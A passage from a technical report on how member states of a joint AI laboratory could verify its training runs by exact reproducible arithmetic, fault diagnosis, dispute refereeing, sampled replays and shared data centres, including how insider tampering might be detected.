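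Each of the three expressions is an upper limit on *T*. The first, for example, treats every *b*ₖ as if it were as large as the largest one. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices gives 4.2 million outputs but involves only 4,096 rows, so the statistics take little compute. Each check takes a few operations however long the sum is.

A loose bound can reject a sum that was exact, so CertiSum has two tighter bounds. For the block bound, it calculates the same three expressions for each block of 32 and adds up the results. For the tight bound, it calculates *T* itself by repeating the multiplication with the absolute values of all the entries.

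This example uses blocks of two numbers instead of 32, and the three-digit machine's limit of 1,000 instead of 2²⁴. In the first row, the first block holds the 4-bit values 6 and 1.5 with scale 1, and the second holds 4 and −6 with scale 0.25. In the second row, the first block holds 4 and −1 and the second holds 6 and 0.5, both with scale 1.

The first row's unit is 0.125, so its whole numbers are 48, 12, 8 and −12. The second row's unit is 0.5, and its whole numbers are 8, −2, 12 and 1. The products are 384, −24, 96 and −12, which add up to 444. Multiplying by the two units gives 27.75, the correct answer. *T* is 384 + 24 + 96 + 12 = 516.

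For the row bound, *L*, *M* and *Q* are 80, 48 and 2,656 for the first row and 23, 12 and 213 for the second. The three expressions come to 960, 1,104 and 753. The bound is the smallest of these, 753, so the sum passes. The table shows what happens when the first block has a larger scale, with bounds rounded up.

| Scale of the first block | *T* | Row bound | Block bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
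| 1 | 516 | 753 | 582 | the row bound passes it |
| 2 | 924 | 1,460 | 990 | the block bound passes it |
| 4 | 1,740 | 2,897 | 1,806 | every test fails |

When every test fails, the fast result may still be right, but CertiSum recomputes it from the same 4-bit numbers. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass the test and combine them exactly, or add the products in FP64, which holds whole numbers exactly up to 2⁵³. As a last resort, it adds them in an integer made of 18 words of 32 bits, which is similar to Kulisch's accumulator but much shorter.

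The proof assumes that a matrix unit returns the exact answer whenever FP32 can hold it. A unit that drops low-order digits too early, as the H100's does in FP8, would break this assumption. Rhyner and colleagues say each kernel has to be validated on each type of chip, so a member state adopting the method should run those tests on its own hardware.

### Keeping the blocks in place and merging the totals

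Exact addition helps only if every layout adds the same numbers, and MXFP4 makes that harder because how it rounds a number depends on the others in the same block. For example, when 6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 are again split into blocks of two, the first 0.7 shares a coarse scale with the 6 and rounds to 0.5. The other two share a finer scale and round to 0.75 each, so the rounded numbers add up to exactly 8. If one GPU held only the 6 and another formed its blocks from the remaining numbers, all three 0.7s would round to 0.75 and the rounded numbers would add up to exactly 8.25.

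CertiSum therefore assigns each number to a block by the number's position in the whole matrix, not on a particular GPU. Work can be divided only at block boundaries, which fall at multiples of 32. The batch of 96 tokens in the earlier example could be split into 32 and 64, but not into two micro-batches of 48, because the middle block would need a scale that depends on data the GPU has not yet processed.

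Each GPU then keeps its partial sum as an unrounded whole number until the merge. In the middle row of the table above, suppose one GPU has the first block and another has the second. The only scale on the first GPU is 2, so its natural unit is larger, and its partial sum is 90 units of 0.5. The second GPU's partial sum is 84 units of 0.0625. CertiSum converts the first sum to the smaller unit by multiplying the number of units by 8, which requires no rounding. The total is 720 + 84 = 804 units, or 50.25, the same as on one GPU.

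The GPUs can add these whole numbers as 32-bit integers if their absolute values total less than 2³¹, or in FP64 if they total less than 2⁵³. Rounding each partial sum to FP32 first could change the total. If one GPU held 16,777,217 and another held −16,777,216, the first value would round to 16,777,216 and the total would be 0 instead of 1.

Attention needs more changes, because its output is one sum divided by another. CertiSum computes both sums exactly, merges them across GPUs, and rounds only the final quotient. It uses a fixed reference for each token, whereas ordinary kernels rescale their totals as larger relevance scores appear, and it ignores blocks of text whose weights are far below that reference. Switching to CertiSum would therefore change attention slightly, but every layout would compute the same result.

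The rest of the step has to match too. Rhyner and colleagues used the same shared lookup tables and explicit rounding as in their runs with ordinary kernels, and did part of the loss calculation on the CPU. The exponentials in attention only had to produce the same 4-bit values on both chips, which is easier than matching in FP32. CertiSum updates the weights only after every GPU has repaired its failed checks.

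An auditor benefits because the correct answer doesn't depend on how any chip rounds. A member state could write its own kernels from the mathematical definition and compare them with the laboratory's. RepOps' closed kernels make this check difficult. The member state would also need exact specifications for the conversion to 4 bits, the attention reference and the lookup tables.

### What the tests covered

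Rhyner and colleagues also ran their 200-step comparison of Qwen3-8B-Base with CertiSum, using one GPU and then four on both the AMD MI350X and the NVIDIA GB200. The losses matched bit for bit at all 200 steps, on both web text and source code. Fingerprints of the tensors at each step also matched, as did hashes of the final weights and optimizer states.

In the run that moved through five layouts on AMD GPUs, CertiSum's losses matched those of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at every step, and the weights and optimizer states in its checkpoints matched those of a one-GPU control. The result covers data, tensor and context parallelism, including changes that split sums between GPUs.

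With CertiSum, all 32 of the finished model's answers also stayed the same when it went from one question at a time to batches of four, on one GPU or four. With a BF16 version in PyTorch's deterministic mode, three answers changed on one GPU and seven on four GPUs.

These results are the best evidence so far that a member state with AMD chips could match an NVIDIA run bit for bit. However, the four-GPU test on NVIDIA hardware kept each sum on a single GPU, whereas a laboratory would normally split sums across GPUs. Nobody has reported CertiSum training on several NVIDIA GPUs with split sums. If such a run matched one on a single NVIDIA GPU, the other tests imply that it would also match the runs on the AMD layouts. The proof implies that the two NVIDIA runs should match, provided the kernels meet its assumptions.

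No test used more than four GPUs, and none covered pipeline parallelism or a mixture-of-experts model. Pipeline parallelism should be easy to add, though gradient clipping would need an exact or fixed-order sum across the stages. The runs started from pretrained weights and lasted only 200 steps. The work is a recent preprint, and no independent group appears to have reproduced it.

### What exactness costs

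Rhyner and colleagues timed CertiSum on AMD GPUs with three models of 8 to 14 billion weights. A training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in the same code without the exact arithmetic when the inputs were larger, and 15.4% to 77.3% longer when they were smaller. The table gives CertiSum's time per step as a multiple of the time each of three alternatives took.

| Model, layout and input | MXFP4 without exactness | BF16 | BF16, deterministic |
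|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, 4 × 4,096 tokens | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, tensor parallelism on four, 1 × 16,384 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B, context parallelism on four, 1 × 16,384 | 1.60 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four data-parallel copies, 4 × 4,096 each | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B, tensor parallelism on four, 1 × 4,096 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.34 |

A laboratory that now trains in BF16 could therefore often save time by switching to CertiSum, if MXFP4 gives it a good enough model. The first column applies to a laboratory already training in MXFP4. If EFAI's members spent 100 million GPU-hours on CertiSum training, the range for larger inputs implies they would get as much training as 62 to 89 million GPU-hours would provide without exactness. The equivalent for RepOps was 15 to 19 million.

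The overhead for a real laboratory could be higher. Rhyner and colleagues compared CertiSum with their own code, not with the vendors' MXFP4 kernels, which may be faster. They also published no timings for NVIDIA GPUs.

Most of the overhead seems to come from work that skips the fast route. The check worked well in the forward pass, where fast matrix units handled 89% to 99% of the outputs of the model's main layers and fewer than 1% of those needed recomputing. But attention and nearly all the weight gradients rarely pass the check, so CertiSum sends them straight to the exact kernels, which handle 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a step.

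Steps with exact arithmetic also took 16% to 22% longer on source code than on web text, while step times without it barely changed. Knowing the original result doesn't save an auditor time, because the replay has to do the same exact arithmetic.

### BF16 and FP8

The method suits some other formats, including MXFP6, which also uses scales that are powers of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, uses scales that are a small whole number times a power of two, so its products still become whole numbers. Rhyner and colleagues say both formats would need new bounds and kernels.

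They think 8-bit block formats would work too, but more sums would have to go to the exact kernels. A common FP8 variant runs from about 0.002 to 448, so its values, counted in multiples of the smallest, go up to 229,376. The product of two such numbers can reach about 53 billion, more than 3,000 times the FP32 limit. FP64 could add over 170,000 such products exactly if the blocks shared a scale, but FP64 arithmetic is slow on most AI accelerators. On an H100, the matrix units also drop low-order digits, which would be another obstacle.

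BF16 is harder because each number has its own exponent instead of a shared scale. A product of two BF16 numbers can use 16 significant bits, so adding two products whose sizes differ by more than a factor of about 256 can need more than FP32's 24 bits. Ahrens and colleagues found that slicing numbers within BF16 would limit a sum to 512 terms. They suggest slicing in FP32 instead, which allows about 8.6 billion terms.

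BF16 training with exact sums would probably be several times slower than ordinary BF16 training, because it would not use the matrix units and would take about a dozen operations per product. Nobody appears to have tried it on a language model. The 2019 version of IEEE 754 includes an addition operation designed to speed up this kind of summation, which would shorten the innermost loop on chips that supported it.

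### Thousands of GPUs

A gradient sum runs over tokens, so the width its total needs depends on the batch size, not the number of GPUs. In a batch of 4.7 million tokens with equal scales, the integers for one weight add up to at most about 680 million. A 32-bit integer could hold that, but with only a factor of three to spare for blocks with larger scales. FP64 would leave a factor of about 13 million.

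If 32-bit integers were enough, the all-reduce would send no more data than it does in FP32. FP64 would double the traffic, which is the upper end of what Hoefler and colleagues expect of reproducible schemes. The GPUs would also have to agree on a common unit for each sum, which presumably takes a small extra exchange before the all-reduce. In return, the laboratory could let NCCL choose any algorithm, because a ring and a tree would give the same total. Network switches could also do the integer sums without affecting reproducibility.

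Splitting the work into smaller pieces could be a bigger problem than the network. Checking and choosing a route takes a fixed amount of time for each matrix multiplication, so splitting a matrix among more GPUs makes that time a larger share of the step. With tensor parallelism and the smaller inputs, CertiSum was already 5% to 36% slower than BF16 on two or four GPUs. Every GPU must also wait for the slowest to finish its repairs, and with thousands of GPUs, at least one is more likely to have an unusually large number of them.

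## Telling tampering from a hardware fault or a bug

Suppose the laboratory trains with arithmetic that every member's chips can reproduce, so an honest replay should match bit for bit. A member state replays a segment and gets a different hash. Tampering would explain this, but so would several innocent causes:

- A chip made an arithmetic error, in either the original run or the replay.
- A kernel contains a race, which means its result depends on which thread finishes first.
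- The two sides used different versions of a library, driver or compiler.
- The laboratory used a setting it didn't declare, perhaps because nobody knew it mattered.

The easiest way to narrow down the cause is to repeat the work. The member state should first replay the segment on different chips, because a changed result would point to a problem on its own side. If its result stays the same, the laboratory can rerun the segment on machines it didn't use the first time.

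| Result of the laboratory's rerun | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's original result | a version difference, an undeclared setting, or tampering built into the laboratory's code or data |
| The member state's result | a hardware fault, a race, or tampering that somebody did once and didn't repeat |
| A third result | a race, or another faulty chip |

Repetition can't rule out tampering, because a one-off edit leaves the same pattern as a one-off fault.

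### Chips that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that faults in unprotected logic can still corrupt results.

The latest published rate is from ByteDance's *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), which reported 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training, or about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Older figures are similar. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. With 16,000 GPUs, that is about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, though it counts only faults that stopped the run. In 2023, Google estimated one event every week or two for its Gemini models.

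At ByteDance's rate, a run the size of OPEN-1B (about 34,000 GPU-hours) would have a 2% chance of an incident. EFAI's members would see about 50 incidents a year if they used the 100 million GPU-hours under discussion. The auditor's replay has the same risk per GPU-hour, so some of these faults would occur in the replay.

The true rate could be higher, because Lei and colleagues could count only the errors their detector found. According to a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, measuring the rate of silent errors is a contradiction in terms, because silent errors go undetected.

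*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year, so a chip that passes its checks at the start of a run can fail later. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs, because many faults appear only with a particular kernel, number format or range of values. Four of the GPUs made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in BF16, but two failed in INT8. Integer arithmetic, which OPEN-1B uses, removes rounding differences but doesn't protect a run from faulty hardware.

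Engineers can easily mistake a faulty chip for an ordinary training problem. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that large training runs often suffer loss spikes or subtle losses of quality, and that many of these problems come from the model's design, the data or the training settings. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in six of them, at different steps, and stayed normal in the others.

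### A five-day search for one kernel

A race condition can be just as hard to find. Zhou and colleagues describe a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which the gradient norm triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating the run, changing settings and swapping kernels, without success.

The cause was a race in the backward pass of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. On rare token patterns, the kernel corrupted a few rows of the gradient on one GPU. The optimizer wrote the error into the weights, and the next forward pass spread it to other GPUs. The loss matched that of a correct run exactly at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. By the time the loss had visibly diverged, most GPUs held wrong numbers. The race had been in PyTorch's kernel for seven years.

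OpGuard, a tool built by Zhou and colleagues, looks for the earliest operation at which two runs differ. In three stages, it compares a suspect run with a reference run, which may be a repeat of the same run or one with a different kernel or software version.

To choose where to compare the two programs, OpGuard runs both for a few steps and records which model operations start work on the GPU, such as a linear layer, a normalisation or an attention block. It compares the outputs of these operations because any faithful implementation has to produce them, whereas the kernels underneath may merge steps or use temporary storage that another version lacks.

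At each chosen operation, the GPU XORs the words of every input and output tensor into a 32-bit fingerprint. Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 if an odd number of the words have a 1 in that position. For example, the 4-bit words 1011, 0110 and 0001 give 1100. Changing the first word to 1010 changes the fingerprint to 1101. The GPU can compute XOR quickly because the order of the words doesn't affect the result.

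The two logs rarely match line by line, because one run may merge two operations or start them in a different order. OpGuard aligns the logs by first pairing operations that are easy to identify in both, which divides them into short windows. Within each window, it finds the best pairing that keeps the order and leaves unmatched entries as gaps. It then reads through the pairs until it finds a pair whose fingerprints differ.

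For example, a mixture-of-experts block might send tokens to their experts, normalise them, run the experts and combine the outputs. If the fingerprints first differ at the last operation, engineers know to check how the outputs are combined. Zhou and colleagues tested the alignment on nine pairs of logs, and it found the expected operation in all of them, including one pair in which 7% of the entries had no counterpart.

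### Twenty production bugs

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures. Sorted by cause, they fall roughly into four groups:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results that depend on timing | 7 | the embedding race |
| Differences between two correct versions or set-ups | 5 | two implementations of AdamW that add in different orders |
| Ordinary programming errors | 6 | a name clash that reset part of the optimizer's state on resuming |
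| Faulty hardware | 2 | one flipped bit that sent a token to the wrong expert |

Two of the programming errors would complicate an audit. The name clash made a resumed run diverge at once, and an auditor resumes from a checkpoint every time it replays a segment. The other error let a validation test during training overwrite numbers that the next step needed. A laboratory could easily leave such a test out of its declared settings, since it isn't supposed to affect the weights.

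Diagnosing the 11 failures with reliable records had taken between four hours and 14 days by hand. The engineers estimated that it took 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard, which includes reading the results but not rerunning the job. OpGuard's standard mode slows training by 25% to 45%, and checking every operation nearly doubles training time.

A lighter mode runs continuously, adds about 1% overhead, and checks only the data that GPUs exchange. Zhou and colleagues report that it detected more than 21 cases of silent corruption. The 21 machines they identified had all passed the vendors' health checks. Zheng and colleagues report that a separate ByteDance system found 40 faulty GPUs, but the two systems work together, so the totals may overlap.

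None of the 20 failures was deliberate, though the engineers weren't looking for sabotage. An auditor should expect most mismatches to be innocent too, at least until both sides have replayed many segments without trouble.

OpGuard would also need changes before an auditor could rely on it to detect tampering by an insider. XOR ignores order, so swapping two rows of a matrix leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and so does flipping the same bit in two words. Random errors rarely cancel like this, but an insider could choose changes that do. A cryptographic hash would detect such changes but take more compute. Engineers also add rules that make OpGuard ignore harmless differences, such as unused padding, and typically find 2 to 10 of these on a new model. In an audit, both sides would have to agree on each rule.

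### Runs that OpGuard does not compare

OpGuard fixes the random seeds, data order, kernels and the way the network adds up gradients before it compares two runs. Zhou and colleagues treat runs with different reduction trees as different configurations that engineers shouldn't compare. In one of the 20 failures, training drifted on some types of server because NCCL had chosen a different tree there, and engineers took three days to find the cause.

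Changing the degree of tensor parallelism also regroups sums, so OpGuard has a simulation mode for it. The software behaves as if several GPUs share each matrix, but each GPU holds the full matrix and does the whole calculation. The exchanges between GPUs still take place but don't change any numbers. The result should match a single-GPU run bit for bit, so any difference comes from something other than the grouping of sums. In one open-source case, the loss changed with the degree of tensor parallelism, and the simulation traced this to a vocabulary table that the software padded to a different size for each degree.

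Simulation mode can't recreate an original run that split its sums across GPUs. The laboratory would have to train in simulation mode from the start, which would defeat the purpose of tensor parallelism because every GPU would need room for the full matrices.

Zhou and colleagues also list comparing GPUs with NPUs (accelerators designed specifically for neural networks) among OpGuard's uses, but they report no results from this, and they were still building the tracing software for NPUs. So there is no published evidence that the method works across vendors. With ordinary kernels, the first mismatch between two vendors' chips would probably be a rounding difference in one of the first matrix multiplications.

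Changing the number of GPUs causes a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job from 128 GPUs to 64 changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. That difference would hide a fault, and presumably a small deliberate change, unless the replay reproduced the original layout's arithmetic.

### A fault as an excuse

A laboratory that blames a faulty GPU for a mismatch may be unable to prove it. Zheng and colleagues found faulty GPUs that gave wrong results in anywhere from 100% to 0.000001% of replays. At the lowest rate, engineers would need about 100 million replays to expect one error. An insider who edited the run could therefore blame the mismatch on a hardware fault, and failing to reproduce the fault would do little to disprove the claim.

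Blaming a mismatch on a hardware fault is more plausible in a large run. At ByteDance's rate, a run of 20 million GPU-hours would have about ten incidents, so an eleventh mismatch caused by tampering wouldn't stand out.

If the laboratory checked for hardware faults throughout the original run, few would go undetected, and an unexplained mismatch would be more suspicious. Lei and colleagues built a system that flags suspicious results with a lightweight check and confirms them with a more thorough one, which slows training by 0.86%. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, executes every operation twice. Many training programs already repeat the forward pass to save memory, and reusing that repetition kept the overhead to between 3% and 14% on up to 32 GPUs.

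OPEN-1B's software hashed the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state at every step, so an auditor could see which changed first. If the gradients agree but the updated weights don't, for example, the problem lies in the optimizer or in an edit to the weights. Logs like OpGuard's could narrow it further. If one operation's output matches in both runs but the next operation's input doesn't, something changed the numbers in between. A hardware fault is an unlikely cause, because Zheng and colleagues found that their corruption didn't come from memory, but a race between copying data and using it could still produce the same pattern.

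The member state doesn't always have to settle the cause. If it audits while training continues, the laboratory can go back to the last checkpoint that matched and train again from there. This keeps the unexplained change out of the final weights, whatever its cause, but the laboratory has to redo all the training since that checkpoint.

### Searching for the step in dispute

If each side stands by its own result, a third party has to decide, preferably without repeating the run. Gensyn designed *Verde* for customers who pay several companies to do the same training job and get different results. It builds on a 2013 procedure by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, which relies on the fact that two parties who start from the same state and finish in different ones must have diverged at some step.

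The 2013 procedure uses binary search. For a run of 85,000 steps, both sides give the referee a hash of their state after step 42,500. If the hashes agree, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The referee repeats this on that half, and after 17 rounds a single step is left, because 85,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072).

*Verde* uses fewer rounds by comparing more hashes in each. If the two sides divide the run into 20 parts, the stretch in dispute shrinks from 85,000 steps to 4,250, then to 213, 11 and finally 1, in four rounds. To produce the finer hashes, each side has to retrain about 4,500 steps in total, or 5% of the run. With 100 parts, it takes three rounds and about 860 steps of retraining, but each side stores five times as many checkpoints. If both sides had logged a hash at every step, they could skip the retraining at this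 stage.

Next, the two sides list every operation in the disputed step, including the backward pass and the optimizer. Each entry names the operation, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry on which they differ, and what it does next depends on the difference:

- If the operations themselves differ, the referee checks which one belongs to the declared model.
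- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the agreed checkpoint, the declared data or an earlier operation that both sides accept.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that one operation.

Only the last case requires any model arithmetic, and it needs little memory because even the largest matrix multiplication splits into pieces that need only tens of megabytes. An undeclared document would normally show up in the second case, because its tokens don't match the declared batch. Each checkpoint's hash covers the whole list of operations, so a party can't invent a different list later in the dispute.

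If at least one party is honest, the referee accepts that party's result. If both are dishonest, it exposes one and accepts the other's wrong answer. But the procedure doesn't distinguish a dishonest party from one with a broken chip. A member state whose GPU made an error would lose the dispute, so it should rerun the disputed operation on other hardware before the referee rules.

The search also handles one-off faults poorly. When the laboratory retrains the disputed stretch, the fault probably won't recur, and the laboratory's new hashes will match the member state's instead of its own published checkpoint. The laboratory then has to concede, but nobody learns what happened in the original run. The same would happen if an insider had edited the weights once.

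### A referee between states

*Verde* lets the customer act as referee and doesn't discuss governments. In a joint laboratory, the referee could be any member that neither hosts the cluster nor made the complaint, which would leave five candidates if there were seven members. The referee recomputes only one operation, so even a member without a large cluster could do it. All five could also recompute the operation separately and publish their hashes, so that no government would have to trust another's ruling. An outside body would be more neutral, but the operation's inputs can include part of the model's weights, which the members may not want to share.

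The members would have to agree on rules before any dispute. They would need a deadline for each reply, for instance, because a party that expects to lose could stop answering.

If the laboratory trains with ordinary kernels, the choice of chip matters more than the choice of referee. *Verde* assumes that the referee and both parties get identical bits from the same operation. If the laboratory used NVIDIA GPUs and the member state used AMD ones, they could get different answers without either having tampered, and the referee would side with whichever party had the same kind of chip. The rules would have to set the laboratory's exact GPU model and software versions as the standard, and the member state would have to replay on matching hardware or an emulator.

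*Hawkeye*'s emulator takes just under a minute to compute one large matrix product. That is far too slow for an auditor replaying a training step but fast enough for a referee settling one dispute. Both parties would have to accept the emulator as accurate.

*Verde* depends on RepOps, whose standard is a fixed set of rules instead of a chip, so the referee could use any supported processor. But Gensyn's kernels are closed, so the referee would be relying on the same code as both parties. Under CertiSum, a referee could compute the disputed sum with ordinary whole-number arithmetic on any computer, and the other members could check the ruling on their own machines, whoever made them.

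## What a member state could check on its own cluster

A referee can settle a dispute over a single operation with little compute, but someone first has to find the step that went wrong. The member state can find it only by replaying parts of the run, so its chance of success depends on how much it can replay.

### Sampling the OPEN-1B run

Donaghy and colleagues timed one server with eight H100s at 42,100 tokens a second. At that speed, the run's 400 billion tokens take about 21,000 GPU-hours, or 110 days on one such server. The original training took about 32,000 GPU-hours. The replay needs fewer because it skips the hashing and the traffic between servers.

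Suppose an insider edits the weights after step 40,000 and training then continues without further tampering. Every later step follows correctly from the edited weights, so replaying any of them gives a match. Only a replay that covers the edit will fail. If an insider has altered *k* steps and an auditor replays a random share *p* of all steps, the chance of catching at least one altered step is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

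| Share replayed | Time on one eight-GPU server | One altered step | Ten | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 hours | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 11 days | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 55 days | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Like Cankaya's random checks, sampling is well suited to catching cheating that has to go on for a long time. To be 95% sure of finding a single edit, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run.

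The table assumes that the auditor can start from any step. To replay step 40,051, it needs the weights and optimizer averages as they stood after step 40,050, but Gensyn published those only for every hundredth step. The auditor would have to start from step 40,000 and replay the 50 steps in between first. If it picked a tenth of all steps at random, about ten would fall in each stretch of 100, and reaching the last of them would take about 92 steps on average, so the auditor would replay about nine-tenths of the run.

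A member state could replay whole segments instead of individual steps, but this makes it easier for an insider to avoid detection. If he puts all fifty altered steps into one segment of 100, an auditor who replays a random tenth of the segments has a 10% chance of catching him, compared with 99.5% for an auditor who replays a random tenth of the individual steps.

A lottery during training would solve this without storing every state. The laboratory keeps the last 100 states, which for OPEN-1B would take about 1.6 TB, and publishes the hash of each. The auditor then draws ten of the 100 steps at random, and the laboratory saves the starting states for those ten and deletes the rest. If the laboratory knew the draw before it published the hashes, an insider could avoid the chosen steps.

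Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how rival states could check each other's AI projects, warn about a related trick called gluing. Someone joins the records of two different runs, and random sampling will probably miss this because only the join is false. They recommend running a test that takes very little computing on every segment, instead of one that takes a lot on a few. For example, the auditor can measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and look for a jump, though this would not reveal a small edit.

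The members could also share the work. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps until together they cover the whole run. If seven states ran a laboratory, the six that didn't host the cluster could replay all of OPEN-1B for about 3,500 GPU-hours each. Each would rely on the other five for most of the result. A dishonest insider working with someone on an auditing team would want his edit to fall in that team's share, so the members should assign shares by lot after the laboratory has published its hashes, and assign some segments to two states.

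### A frontier-sized run

OPEN-1B is tiny, so these costs are a poor guide to those of a model that governments would pool money to build. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a better guide, although newer frontier runs are probably larger. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts Llama's training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ BF16 operations a second, and Gensyn's ordinary PyTorch version reached 40% of that on one server. At the same efficiency, Llama's training would take about 26 million GPU-hours.

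The table multiplies this by three slowdown factors. The first column assumes chips like the host's and ignores the few per cent that a deterministic mode adds. The second uses 1.6, about the worst slowdown measured for CertiSum on larger inputs, and the third uses 6.8, the slowdown for RepOps on one server.

| Share replayed | No slowdown | 1.6 times slower | 6.8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
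| 1% | 0.26 million GPU-hours | 0.42 million | 1.8 million |
| 10% | 2.6 million | 4.2 million | 18 million |
| 100% | 26 million | 42 million | 180 million |

If EFAI's seven members split the 100 million GPU-hours a year under discussion equally, each would contribute about 14 million. Replaying a tenth of a Llama-sized run would use between a fifth and a third of one member's yearly share in the first two columns, and more than the whole share in the third. Six members could replay the whole run at the 1.6 slowdown using 7 million GPU-hours each, or half of each member's yearly share. These hours would have to be added to the training hours or taken from them.

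Published cost estimates for a training run like Llama's range from $60 million to $120 million, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Replaying a tenth of the run on similar chips would then cost very roughly $6 million to $12 million. That seems affordable for a government, but the replay would have only a 10% chance of finding a single edit.

A small cluster would also be slow. If a step takes ten seconds on the original 16,384 GPUs, it takes at least 21 minutes on 128 GPUs of the same type, and a segment of 100 steps takes a day and a half. The member can't use a much smaller cluster, because the weights alone fill 810 GB in BF16 and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. So Gensyn's single-machine audit doesn't work for a model of this size, at least on one GPU.

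Storage for the starting states also grows. One hundred sets of Llama-sized weights take 81 TB, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call modest next to the storage frontier clusters already have. A full replay also needs the two optimizer averages, which bring the total to about 405 TB if the laboratory stores them in FP32.

### What the host has to hand over

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list what a checker needs to rerun part of a training run: the checkpoints, data, settings, random seeds and code. They expect that a data centre could start keeping such records in less than a year. But the records contain everything a thief would want. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures this would be among the most sensitive information a government holds, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

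A joint laboratory has an easier version of this problem, because its members presumably expect to share the finished model. But they may not want every member to hold a full copy, and Forethought's proposal is designed to prevent that. A replay needs all of the weights, unencrypted, on the auditor's machines, so if six members audit, somebody could steal a checkpoint from any of six more sites. The laboratory could limit the damage by releasing only checkpoints from early in the run, when the model is still weak, but then an insider would make his change near the end.

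The member state has five ways to check the run, which differ mainly in what leaves the host and who has to trust whom.

| Method | The member must trust | The host must trust | What leaves the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips and layout | the chipmaker | each auditing member | weights, optimizer state, data, code |
| Emulating the host's chips | whoever wrote the emulator | each auditing member | the same |
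| Reproducible arithmetic | whoever wrote the shared kernels, unless it writes its own | each auditing member | the same |
| Joint data centre | the chipmaker and the people guarding the site | the people guarding the site | the same, but to one place |
| Cryptographic proofs | the mathematics, a public checking program and a device on the host's network | that the network device leaks nothing | hashes and proofs |

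### Replaying on the member's own machines

Replaying the run on the host's type of chip is the cheapest method and needs the least prior agreement. The laboratory has to train in deterministic mode and record its layout, and the member has to buy or rent the right GPUs and add numbers in the same groups as the original run. However, as with RepOps' closed kernels, a repeatable fault in the vendor's software would affect both runs and go unnoticed.

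With an emulator, a member state could check the run without the host's chips, but at this scale it could only do spot checks. At the speed Cankaya hopes for, a thousand large server processors would need about half a day to emulate one ten-second step of the Llama-sized run. An emulator also makes the member independent of the vendor, because the member can write it itself and test it against a real chip.

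Reproducible arithmetic instead slows the host's training, roughly fivefold for OPEN-1B on six servers, and afterwards any member with supported chips can check the result. Of the three methods, only this one lets a state with AMD hardware replay an NVIDIA run at normal accelerator speeds. But the members have to choose it before the first step. If they fall out halfway through an ordinary run, switching won't make the steps already trained reproducible.

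None of the three reduces what the host must hand over. The member needs the same files whichever chips it uses.

### A data centre that no member controls alone

The members could instead build one site together and send the sensitive files only there. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, call this a neutral, mutually verified data centre. The parties build, maintain and guard it jointly, and they use it to run calculations on data that none of them can see. For a training run it would work like this:

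1. During training, the host publishes hashes of its states, data and code, which reveal nothing about the contents.
2. The members draw the steps to check.
3. The host sends the files for those steps, encrypted, to the joint site, where the machines confirm that they fit the published hashes.
4. The site replays the steps and reports only whether the results match.
5. The site deletes the files, in a way that the host can check.

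This would suit a joint laboratory well. The members could equip the site with the same type of GPU the laboratory uses, so an ordinary deterministic run would be enough and they would avoid the overhead of cross-vendor arithmetic. About 600 H100s could replay a tenth of the Llama-sized run in six months.

Securing such a cluster is harder than doing the computing. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" but rate partially rerunning workloads as moderately feasible within one to five years. Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the things still to be built. Confidential computing would help. It is a feature of some chips that encrypts data so that the machine's own operators can't read it, and that runs only approved code. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that NVIDIA's version worked on only one GPU at a time and wasn't designed to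 resist advanced physical attacks. The first limit may no longer apply, but the second would matter more at a site where several governments' staff have access.

Harack and colleagues also point out that nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so the partners in a joint site still have to trust the company that made its GPUs. This is a serious concern between the United States and China, the sort of case these reports address. It should matter much less to seven European states that have agreed to train on the same company's chips anyway.

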